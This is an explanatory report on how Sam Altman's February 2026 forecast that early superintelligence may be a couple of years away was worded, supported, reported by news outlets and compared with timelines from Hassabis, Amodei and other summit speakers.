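# How Sam Altman's February 2026 superintelligence forecast was received

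## What Altman said in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. The remark took up about forty seconds of an eight-minute speech. Journalists, rival executives, AI researchers, governments and critics of OpenAI responded to it for months, some of them addressing a looser claim than the one he made.

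Altman spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Governments had held three earlier summits in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. New Delhi's was the first in the Global South, according to PMIndia's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*, an interview with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. More than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. The leaders of Brazil, France and Spain came in person, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the heads of Alphabet and Anthropic. One participant reported that hardly anyone came from China, where it was New Year. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, describe the hosts'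 pitch as a bid to stop the United States and China from deciding AI's future alone. Altman opened by praising Indian AI and the 100 million Indians who use ChatGPT every week.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's charter defines it in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman has come to dislike the term, and in October 2025 called it "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans, but OpenAI's use of the word has changed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, used it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence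 soon* gives another of the company's definitions, "vastly smarter than humans". In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that once AI could make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans, it would "start to feel like" superintelligence, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which Fortune first ran that month. This is a narrower standard, because a system could meet it in one area of chemistry and be mediocre at most other things.

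### The wording

Altman said OpenAI believed that "on our current trajectory" it "may be only a couple of years away" from "early versions of true superintelligence". Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), a transcript of the session, and a time-coded transcript on Dailymotion match word for word on the forecast. They differ in other places, and Digital Watch's garbles a sentence about safety.

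"On our current trajectory" makes the forecast conditional on AI continuing to improve at its recent pace. If progress slows for lack of chips, electricity or ideas, the forecast no longer applies, but that does not make it wrong. "We believe" makes it a report of opinion inside OpenAI, which is useful because the company sees its own unreleased models, but is still only an opinion. "May" gives no probability, since someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 80% can both use the word. Read literally, "a couple of years" points to February 2028, though in his next sentence he referred to the end of 2028, and he was probably not counting months.

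"Early versions" is the hardest phrase to pin down because Altman set no threshold for it. The closest he came to a test was saying that a superintelligence could, "at some point on its development curve", run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", and do better research than the best scientists. He did not say that this point comes early, so a system could count as an early version and do neither. In Fortune's same-day report, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026), the headline put an AI that outperforms chief executives in the near future, which is a stronger claim than Altman made.

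Altman then said that if OpenAI was right, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than everywhere else combined. This claim depends on his superintelligence forecast, so it goes untested if early superintelligence doesn't arrive in time. He also hedged the conclusion with "could" and named no unit of intellectual capacity, without which nobody can calculate the comparison.

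The forecast concerns how good the best system is, while the data-centre claim concerns how much of the world's thinking happens in data centres. A vast number of merely competent systems could do most of that thinking without any of them being superintelligent. People could also still do most of it after a superintelligence was built, if it were too expensive to run in many copies. Evidence for either claim is therefore weak evidence for the other, even though Altman presented them as a single thought.

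He called this "an extraordinary statement to make", granted that "of course we could be wrong", and said that it "really bears serious consideration". The admission adds nothing, since he had already said "may". The request for serious consideration matters more because it does not depend on the forecast coming true. If superintelligence had a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2028, for example, it would deserve a government's attention even though it would probably not arrive by then.

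Altman said only that superintelligence "may" arrive, so its absence in March 2028 would not prove him wrong. He would still get the credit if a system that everyone accepts as superintelligent appeared in 2027, and critics can fairly object to wording that creates this imbalance. Because he gave no probability, readers can't score him as they could a forecaster who gives numbers, by checking whether events rated at 30% happen about three times in ten.

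Still, anyone who makes this forecast in earnest thinks the chance is more than negligible, and people can dispute that before 2028. Arguments that present methods cannot produce superintelligence, or that progress is about to stall, bear directly on what Altman said. Someone can argue that superintelligence will probably take longer than two years without contradicting him.

### The evidence he offered

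Altman gave his reasons for the forecast in the first half-minute of the speech, before making it. He said that in a little over a year, AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics. He cited no particular results, but OpenAI published some in both fields in the two weeks around the speech.

The mathematics came from First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that 11 mathematicians released on 5 February. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted the attempts on 14 February. On 20 February the company said that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind. The model was still in training. It solved two of the problems when a researcher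 first tried it and at least three more as training went on, which gave outsiders a fairly direct view of a "trajectory". The conditions were loose, however. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked for fuller arguments after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that a controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. It also said that a university department in the right fields could conceivably solve many of the ten in a week.

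Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* was less optimistic that February, concluding that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Altman was more positive than his own company, putting the score at seven out of ten in an interview in New Delhi that week, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the conversation, *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), dated 13 February, concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict how particles interact by calculating amplitudes, and according to a textbook argument, one class of gluon amplitudes is zero. The paper identifies a special alignment of the particles' momenta for which the argument fails. The human authors calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, which produced very complicated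 expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A second, internal version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The formula also satisfied a standard recursion relation, an independent way of building such amplitudes step by step.

These results support Altman's description of the pace. They come from fields where a proof or a calculation can settle whether the machine was right, so they are far more relevant to his example of the scientist than to his example of the chief executive, whose decisions nobody can check that way. The pace he described also depends on how capable the systems were at the start. In the speech, he said the systems of a year earlier "struggled" with school mathematics; in the interview, according to the Stellar Moments summary, he said they had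 been doing "okay" at it. Even if the past year's progress was fast, predicting superintelligence in two more years requires assuming that the pace will hold.

In the same interview, with Anant Goenka of the Indian Express, Altman gave a reason to think that it might. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that he said the AI OpenAI uses internally is speeding up its own research. He called AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", and expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", takeoff being the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Stellar Moments, when Goenka took him to mean that AGI was a few years off, Altman replied that he had been talking about superintelligence. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, future progress will be faster than past progress suggests, and a two-year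 horizon seems less odd. The speech left out this argument, although it is stronger than the list of results in mathematics and physics. Altman also told Goenka that change would come more slowly than people in the industry predict, because they underestimate society's inertia. He was talking about jobs there, and the two views are compatible, because a laboratory can have a superintelligence well before it affects most workplaces.

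### His earlier dates

The New Delhi forecast was the latest in a series. In the 2023 text on governance, Altman and his co-founders called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. A year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly a little sooner. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay dated 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", a phrase people still quote, but added that it might take longer.

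From that date, it is 1,244 days to 19 February 2028, two years after the speech, and 1,560 days to the end of 2028. Whether these dates fit the old range depends on where "a few thousand" begins. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) used a range of 2,000 to 5,000 days, or March 2030 to June 2038, which begins more than a year after the 2028 dates. VentureBeat had pointed out that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, and the 2028 dates fit the old range, near its early end, only if it begins there, in June 2027. On the ordinary meaning of "a few", the forecast had moved closer. Some of the change may be because the essay forecast superintelligence, while the speech forecast early versions of it.

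Altman's forecast had hardly changed in the five months before the summit. In the September 2025 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he thought that "in another couple of years" AI could plausibly make the discoveries that he would begin to call superintelligence. Read as literally as the New Delhi sentence, that gives the autumn of 2027, slightly earlier than February 2028. In the same interview he said he would be "very surprised" if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things that humans cannot, had not arrived by 2030. If 2030 comes without such models, he will have been mistaken by his own account. Unfortunately for anyone checking his forecasts, he did not repeat that prediction in New Delhi.

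The following month, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, in The Decoder, reported that the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman restated both as goals rather than predictions in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), adding, "We may totally fail at this goal". Still, March 2028 is within weeks of a literal "couple of years" from the New Delhi speech, and the argument about faster takeoff requires an automated AI researcher. The forecast was most likely a public version of the company's internal roadmap, though Altman did not draw the connection on stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September 2026, kept the March 2028 date and reported that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached the intern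 goal. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Two more statements from late 2025 show how OpenAI's confidence varied with the date. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, said the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, an anniversary essay from December, Altman wrote that the company was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within ten more years. He therefore thought superintelligence was possible by 2028 and nearly certain by 2035. These views are consistent, but a reader who knew only the New Delhi sentence could miss how wide a range of dates he allowed.

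### What he drew from it

Altman spent about three of his eight minutes on three "core beliefs" that he said guide OpenAI as it prepares for the possibility of superintelligence. One was that wide access to AI, which he called democratisation, is the only fair and safe path, because control by one company or country "could lead to ruin". He accepted that some things will go wrong when control is shared, but preferred that to a single irreversible catastrophe. Another was societal resilience. He argued that making each AI system safe is not enough, because openly available biology models will be able to help people create new pathogens whatever careful laboratories do, and society needs defences against them. OpenAI's November text had compared this to how cybersecurity developed around the internet. The last was that nobody can predict how AI will develop, so many people should have a stake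 in shaping it, and companies should release systems step by step to give society time to adjust.

Altman closed by saying that the world "urgently" needed safeguards. He said it might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate countries on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change. OpenAI had proposed such a body nearly three years earlier, in 2023. Under that proposal, any project above a set level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Altman mentioned none of those powers in New Delhi, though the omission may mean nothing, since he spoke for only eight minutes. He was also more tentative about the need for such a body, saying the world "may" need one where OpenAI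 had written that it was "likely to eventually need" one. Yet superintelligence had been perhaps ten years off in 2023, and early versions were now perhaps two years off.

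## How news organisations reported the forecast

In much of the world, coverage of Altman's speech focused on this closing appeal for safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* (2026), an early version of a story by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), is almost entirely about the speech. It reports the comparison with the IAEA, the warning against centralised AI, the number of Indians who use ChatGPT and Altman's confidence that people will find better jobs, but does not mention superintelligence.

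Indian business and technology outlets gave the forecast more space, though several altered it. The table below compares 15 reports with Digital Watch's transcript. The reports came from web searches for coverage of the speech and the summit, and were chosen for variety. They include coverage from Indian news and business outlets, trade publications, news agencies and American outlets, as well as one article from three months later. The sample is not representative, because all the reports are in English and search engines make some outlets much easier to find than others. The reports are also not independent of one another, because outlets reprint agency copy and borrow from each other.

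### How prominent the forecast was

AFP's story ran in Hong Kong as RTHK's *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation* (2026), in Turkey as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI's Altman tells leaders regulation 'urgently' needed* (2026), and in India as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* and NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Says AI Regulation 'Urgently' Needed At India Summit*. A day later, *World leaders to declare shared stance on AI at India summit*, from the South African broadcaster eNCA, still identified the speech by the word "urgently". The later versions in Hürriyet Daily News and on NDTV also covered Bill Gates's withdrawal from the summit, Google's subsea cables and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani's comments on jobs. In a passage about electricity, they mentioned companies racing "to develop super-intelligent systems", but they did not report that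 Altman had just given a date for superintelligence.

AFP's main message was Altman's statement that regulation was urgently needed, which he made as a concession near the end of his speech. He had been arguing for shared control of AI, and added that this did not mean doing without "regulation or safeguards". The forecast had a bigger part in his argument, since he introduced his three core beliefs with the words "As we prepare for this possibility". Associated Press' *Modi pitches India as an artificial intelligence hub at the AI summit* (2026) quoted the first of those beliefs, about democratisation, but left out the forecast. Without it, the quotation reads like an ordinary conference remark about sharing the benefits of technology.

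Editors had a fair case for omitting the forecast, because Altman had said much the same the previous September. The IAEA idea was older still, but AFP could report a change in his tone on regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story noted that a year earlier he had warned that overly tight rules could hold America back. The setting probably mattered too, because governments were about to issue a joint statement and the American delegation opposed international rules. BBC News (2026), in an interview with Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, set Altman's call for regulation against Kratsios's statement that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. A reporter can finish a story about an American executive at odds with Washington the same day, but a forecast for 2028 can't be settled that soon. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Altman and Hassabis' latest warning*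 also led on the need for rules.

Much of the remaining coverage focused on a photograph. Modi had lined up executives on stage and prompted them to raise their joined hands, but Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood side by side without joining theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) was devoted to the moment, as was Fortune's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which connected it with a clash between the two companies over Super Bowl advertising. Axios (2026) covered the week's business deals, then presented the photograph as a sign of growing competition between the laboratories. The Associated Press reported that Altman later said he had been confused about what was happening, so "refused" in Fortune's headline is a little strong.

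News organisations also reported on the summit's disorder. For NBC News, Jett and Perlo described overcrowding, visa problems and a university that had reportedly passed off a Chinese robot dog as its own work. They also discuss how the summits' idea of safety has widened since Bletchley Park, where the main subject was existential risk. A forecast of superintelligence would have fitted well in that discussion, but they mention Altman only for the photograph. Nolan's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by Fortune four days after the speech, opens with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio stuck at a roadblock on his way to discuss the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired. It, too, mentions Altman only for not holding hands. Bloomberg Law's *Modi's Chaotic AI Summit Showed India's Clout and Constraints* (2026) opens with absent speakers and trouble at the doors.

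The Guardian is the clearest exception among the large international outlets. Booth (2026), in *AI hit*, opened with the forecast and used it to ask whether India could import AI without becoming a "vassal state" again. Fortune also included the forecast in its separate story about AI and chief executives, published on the day of the speech, but left it out of two other articles. A single article that omits the forecast therefore can't show that its publisher ignored it. Still, the forecast was a minor item in general international coverage of the summit, well behind regulation, the photograph and the traffic.

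### How the wording changed

Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, quoted both the forecast and the data-centre claim word for word. *Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit* (2026), which carries ANI's text, is time-stamped 35 minutes after the session ended. The Tribune newspaper also ran the text, under the title *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch*. Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026), which drew partly on ANI, quoted the forecast only in fragments but kept the term and the date.

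Other outlets had to decide whom Altman meant by "we". In *India well positioned to lead, shape future of AI*, Goreja (2026) wrote in the daily Business Standard that "the industry" might be a couple of years away, while Outlook Business wrote "the world". Both readings are possible, but they broaden the claim to include competitors, whose unreleased models OpenAI cannot see.

CIOL (2026), an Indian technology site, made a bigger change by replacing superintelligence with AGI. The headline preserved in the article's web address included the phrase "2-year AGI timeline", and the first sentence said Altman had described a path to AGI. Further down, the article correctly applies the two-year timeline to early superintelligence. Altman did not mention AGI in the speech, though the host did when introducing him.

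By May, an article by the Indian broadcaster NDTV was presenting the forecast as one about AGI. It reported that Altman thought AGI possible "as early as 2028" and explained "superintelligence" as "true AGI-level capabilities". The article was mainly about Hassabis, who had just estimated that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. Altman had given an earlier date for something that is, on most definitions, harder to build, so the two men disagreed by more than the year or two that the article implied. The mistake is easy to make because people in the industry also mix up the terms. The same article quotes Elon Musk defining AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

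Some reports gave a later date than Altman did, and others an earlier one. ANI's paraphrase, one line above its exact quotation, says superintelligence will emerge "within the next few years", and The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) says "within a few years". Others wrote "by 2028", probably taking the year from the data-centre claim. They include Harsh Sharma (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026* for the technology magazine PCQuest. Business Today's *OpenAI Chief Says Superintelligence Could Arrive By 2028, Urges Democratic AI Future* (2026) uses 2028 in the headline but "the next few years" in the text. Booth, in the Guardian, gave the earliest date, around the 80th anniversary of India's independence in August 2027, which gave him a neat opening but was only 18 months after the speech. If superintelligence has not arrived by January 2028, a Guardian reader could reasonably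 think the date has passed, while a reader of The Core would expect to wait longer.

Some outlets changed words inside quotation marks. The trade publication DQ India ran two reports that quote the data-centre claim differently, and neither matches the transcript. In *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, Deepali (2026) quotes Altman as saying "more intellectual capacity may reside inside data centres", but he said "could" and was talking about the world's capacity. In *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, Manisha Sharma (2026) begins the quotation with "If our predictions hold" instead of "If we are right". These edits hardly affect the meaning, but Deepali also changes the meaning of another line by quoting Altman as saying that it "is" very hard to outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI systems, when he said that it will be.

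CIOL and both DQ India reports also share a misquotation, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration", which joins two of Altman's sentences and drops several words. Three reporters are unlikely to have made the same edit independently, so the reports probably have a common source. Voice&Data's *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power* (2026) follows Manisha Sharma's article closely but paraphrases most of the quotations.

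MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) was less faithful to the speech. It starts the data-centre quotation at "By the end of 2028", as though the sentence began there, which removes the condition "If we are right". The magazine's round-up of speeches, *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), makes the same cut. The news report also applies Altman's refusal of a "trade-off" to centralised data and computing power, when in the speech he was refusing to accept totalitarianism in exchange for a cancer cure. It then reports that he cited World Bank estimates of jobs at risk, which do not appear in the transcript. The magazine is probably more accurate at one point where Digital Watch's transcript is garbled. It reports Altman as saying that "No AI lab, no AI system" can deliver a good future on its own, which makes sense in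 context.

Il Sole 24 Ore's English page quoted Altman as saying "guarantees" where he had said "safeguards". The page is a machine translation of an Italian article, so his words had been translated from English into Italian and back.

Voice&Data strengthened the forecast. It reported that systems that could emerge within two years might outperform senior executives and leading researchers "in many domains", but Altman had predicted those abilities only "at some point". Manisha Sharma's article makes the same change but includes his qualification in the next paragraph. *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence arrival within years* (2026), published on an AI news site and dated the day of the speech, is more dramatic in tone. It calls the forecast "startling" and says it is already sending "ripples through the global technology community".

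### Hedges and replies

Ten of the 15 reports carried the forecast in February, and five of those kept Altman's admission that "we could be wrong" in some form. Outlook Business and Voice&Data paraphrased the admission, while CIOL and the two DQ India reports used the shared misquotation. ANI had the most accurate text of the forecast but stopped quoting just before the admission.

ANI and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East did quote a later remark, that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong". Altman was talking about the future of AI in general, so readers would not necessarily connect the remark with the date. Omitting the admission did limited harm, however, because all ten reports kept a "may" or a "could" in the body of the article, and none said that superintelligence would definitely arrive. More surprisingly, none of the ten printed Altman's description of the claim as "an extraordinary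 statement to make", so readers did not learn that he himself considered it more than a routine prediction.

| Report | Date (2026) | Term used | Date given for it | "We could be wrong" | Anyone quoted in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI, in *Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit* | 19 February | Superintelligence | A couple of years | Dropped | No |
| Rediff | 19 February | Superintelligence | A couple of years | Dropped | No |
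| Business Standard, Goreja | 19 February | Superintelligence | A couple of years | Dropped | No |
| Outlook Business | February | Superintelligence | A couple of years | Kept, paraphrased | No |
| The Core | 19 February | Superintelligence | Within a few years | Dropped | No |
| CIOL | February | AGI and superintelligence | Two years, potentially by 2028 | Kept, misquoted | No |
| DQ India, Deepali | 19 February | Superintelligence | By 2028; next few years | Kept, misquoted | No |
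| DQ India, Manisha Sharma | 19 February | Superintelligence | Within two years | Kept, misquoted | No |
| Voice&Data | February | Superintelligence | Within two years | Kept, paraphrased | No |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | February | Superintelligence | A couple of years | Dropped | No |
| AFP, in The Korea Times | 19 February | Forecast absent | – | – | – |
| Associated Press | 20 February | Forecast absent | – | – | – |
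| NBC News, Jett and Perlo | 20 February | Forecast absent | – | – | – |
| Fortune, Nolan | 23 February | Forecast absent | – | – | – |
| NDTV | May | AGI, equated with superintelligence | As early as 2028; within two years | Dropped | A sceptic, on Hassabis's date |

The comparison shows what these outlets told their readers, not what the readers believed. Readers may have dismissed "by 2028" as salesmanship, or come away certain even after seeing every hedge. The five comments under the ANI text are no substitute for a survey, since nobody knows who wrote them or how typical they are. Only one addresses the forecast, calling it "scary". The others are about jobs, students, OpenAI's closed models and India's digital infrastructure.

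No report in the sample quotes anyone responding to Altman's date. Goreja's story went up 73 minutes after the session ended, which partly excuses the omission. The Core had until the evening and quoted two other speakers at length, Amodei and Vishal Sikka, founder of the AI company Vianai. Amodei talked about how slowly businesses adopt what AI can already do, which is compatible with almost any date for superintelligence. Sikka described a developer who, working alone, took 14 days to rebuild a public service that had taken 15 people nine months. He also said that AI still makes things up and doesn't understand the real world. A reporter could have put that to Altman as an objection, but the article presents it as part of a "shared narrative" of progress and friction.

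An NDTV article in May did include a sceptic. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, doubted that current models could reproduce realistic human behaviour and said that original training data was running short. But he was responding to Hassabis's date, and the article then gave Altman's earlier date without comment.

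## Timelines given by other summit speakers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave keynotes on the same day as Altman. Amodei spoke at ten in the morning, and Hassabis followed Altman at half past one. Both told the audience roughly how far off they thought very capable AI was. Altman named the shortest period of the three, so his forecast can just about be called the most aggressive of the keynotes, in the sense of naming the earliest date. That description no longer fits if Amodei's remarks at Davos a month earlier are included.

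### The dates they gave

Hassabis gave two different timelines for AGI. At a session before the main speeches, he said it was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", as Business Today (2026) quotes him. Business Today dates the session to Tuesday 17 February. *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026), which the Indian news agency IANS filed on Wednesday the 18th, dates it to that day and is probably right. In his keynote on the 19th, he said "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes the same words, so the change is unlikely to be a transcription error.

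The rest of the sentence hardly changed. Both times Hassabis spoke of a "threshold moment" and spelled out the abbreviation AGI, so this looks like a stock line in which he changed the number. Read literally, the change is large, because the first range runs from February 2031 to February 2034 and the second ends where the first begins. He probably thinks of five years as somewhere near the middle of his range and rounds it differently from day to day. That seems more likely than that Altman's speech, 45 minutes earlier, had pulled his date forward, since he didn't mention Altman's forecast. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he had put the chance of AGI "within the decade" at 50%, Fortune (2026) reported. If he meant by the end of 2030, a 50% chance within about five years would fit both of his New Delhi answers fairly well.

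He has also given later dates. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* describes an interview in which he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, and Digital Watch noted alongside the keynote that he had previously predicted five to ten years. Later in 2026, his estimate had fallen to two or three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Kanchwala summarizes Hassabis's definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. According to Business Today, Hassabis told the New Delhi session that current systems could solve complex mathematics but lacked the stability of human thought. Under this definition, a system that excels in one field must also be dependable in the others to count as AGI.

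In his keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there are "only a small number of years" before AI models surpass "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things". He argued that AI had been improving exponentially for ten years, following "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) He added that the world was "increasingly close" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

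"A small number of years" could mean two or six. Amodei had been more exact at Davos, where Fortune reported that he told an audience AI would take over everything software developers do within a year and would be capable of "Nobel-level" research in several sciences within two. He also said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Fortune put only "Nobel-level" in quotation marks, so the unqualified "would" is the magazine's wording. Amodei may have added a qualification that Fortune left out, as several reports from New Delhi left out Altman's "we could be wrong."

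The Core's account of Vishal Sikka's remarks gives no date for AGI or superintelligence. Sikka talked about what people could already do with AI, citing a distributor that took days instead of a year to decide on leaving a market. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, spoke on 19 February, and his speech was published as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026). His view of AGI appears in NDTV's *Google's AI boss Demis Hassabis predicts AGI within 3-4 years* (2026), from May, which quotes him as seeing a "wide consensus" that it is coming "sooner rather than later". This prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, gave the most distant timeline. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he answered a question about near-term superintelligence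 with "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime.

The table lists the dated statements in order. The fifth column counts from the month each man spoke and is based on a literal reading of his words, which is probably stricter than any of them intended.

| Speaker | Occasion (2026) | What he dated | Wording | Literal date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Davos, January | AI doing the work of all software developers | Within a year (paraphrase) | January 2027 | Fortune |
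| Amodei | Davos, January | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields | Within two years (paraphrase) | January 2028 | Fortune |
| Hassabis | Davos, January | AGI | 50% chance within the decade (paraphrase) | End of 2030 | Fortune |
| Hassabis | New Delhi, 18 February | AGI | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | February 2031 to February 2034 | Business Today |
| Amodei | New Delhi, 19 February, 10:00 | AI surpassing most humans at most things | "only a small number of years" | None | Digital Watch |
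| Altman | New Delhi, 19 February, 12:45 | Early versions of true superintelligence | "may be only a couple of years away" | February 2028 | Digital Watch |
| Hassabis | New Delhi, 19 February, 13:30 | AGI | "maybe within the next five years" | February 2031 | Digital Watch |

### Whether Altman's was the most aggressive

Of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, Altman gave the earliest explicit date. He said two years and Hassabis said five, while Amodei gave no number in his keynote. Another speaker may have given an earlier date during the five-day summit.

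Altman and Hassabis also dated different milestones, superintelligence for Altman and AGI for Hassabis. Chen (2026), in *From AGI to superintelligence*, for the Taiwanese technology publication DigiTimes, called the two keynotes "starkly different visions" of where AI is going and how fast. His headline names both milestones, which NDTV's article later merged. On the usual meanings, AGI comes before superintelligence, so Altman would have to expect AGI by 2028 at the latest, and the two men were further apart than the three years between February 2028 and February 2031. Fortune had reported in January that Altman thought AI was already beginning to slip past AGI. If that puts his AGI in 2026, he and Hassabis differed by about five years on that milestone. Hassabis gave no date for superintelligence in his keynote, but if he expects it after AGI, they differed by at least three years on that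 too.

Altman's and Hassabis's definitions don't quite place AGI and superintelligence on a single scale. In September 2025, Altman said that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it made discoveries that humans could not make unaided. A system could do that in chemistry in 2028 and still fail Hassabis's test for AGI because it was unreliable at things most people find easy. Both forecasts would then come true, with an early superintelligence by Altman's standard arriving three years before AGI by Hassabis's. This order is roughly what one would expect if AI remains uneven in the way Hassabis described at the summit, and it sounds absurd only because the names suggest the reverse.

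Fortune described superintelligence as AI smarter than all humans combined. That is a much higher bar than doing one executive's job or outperforming the best scientists, and by that standard a 2028 date would be far bolder than anything Altman said in New Delhi. Fortune's description is closer to his data-centre claim, which compares machines with humanity as a whole.

Neither Altman nor Hassabis gave a probability in his keynote, but Hassabis's 50% estimate from Davos allows a rough calculation. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the chance is the same in each year until it arrives, then the chance is about 13% a year and about 24% over the first two years. On those assumptions, Hassabis could have said that AGI "may be only a couple of years away" without changing his estimate. The true figure for the first two years is probably lower, because he also said at Davos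 that AGI would not come from models built exactly like today's, and new methods take time to find. Even so, the keynotes may differ partly because Altman gave an early date that he thought possible, while Hassabis gave a timeline closer to his middle estimate.

A proper comparison of the three speakers' timelines would require each of them to answer the same question, such as how likely it is that by the end of 2028 an AI system will do better research than the best scientists in most fields. None of them answered that question in his keynote.

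Apart from the dates, Chen's "starkly different" is too strong. Hassabis asked for humility about a technology whose course nobody fully understands, and Altman said it was important to be humble about what people don't know. Both cited science as evidence of progress. Altman pointed to mathematics and physics, and Hassabis to AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Both also said that AI companies should not settle the future by themselves, and Hassabis wanted governments, artists, social scientists and philosophers in the discussion. The speeches differed in emphasis, since Altman worried mostly about who would control AI, while Hassabis talked about using the scientific method to find out what the systems can do and to build guardrails. But someone who heard both with the dates removed would have had trouble saying which speaker expected faster progress,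 because Hassabis also said that general-purpose models were becoming more capable "almost week by week".

Amodei's forecast is the better test of whether Altman stood alone. The milestone in his keynote, AI that surpasses most humans at most things, sounds lower than Altman's and is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Read literally, it is lower than that definition too, and "geniuses" is a generous word for it, because most people cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray. A system could surpass most humans at both and still be a poor lawyer and a dangerous radiologist.

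But Amodei also defines the country of geniuses as a set of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which "can coordinate at superhuman speed". A large group of fairly able workers who never misunderstand one another and never wait for a meeting might run a company better than any single executive could, even if none of them was exceptional. Running a major company was Altman's first example of what a superintelligence would eventually do. A country of such workers in a data centre is also close to his claim that most of the world's intellectual capacity could sit in data centres by the end of 2028. Amodei's phrase covers both how good the AI is and how much of it there is, which Altman treated in separate sentences. The two men may have been describing nearly the same thing, though only Altman gave a date.

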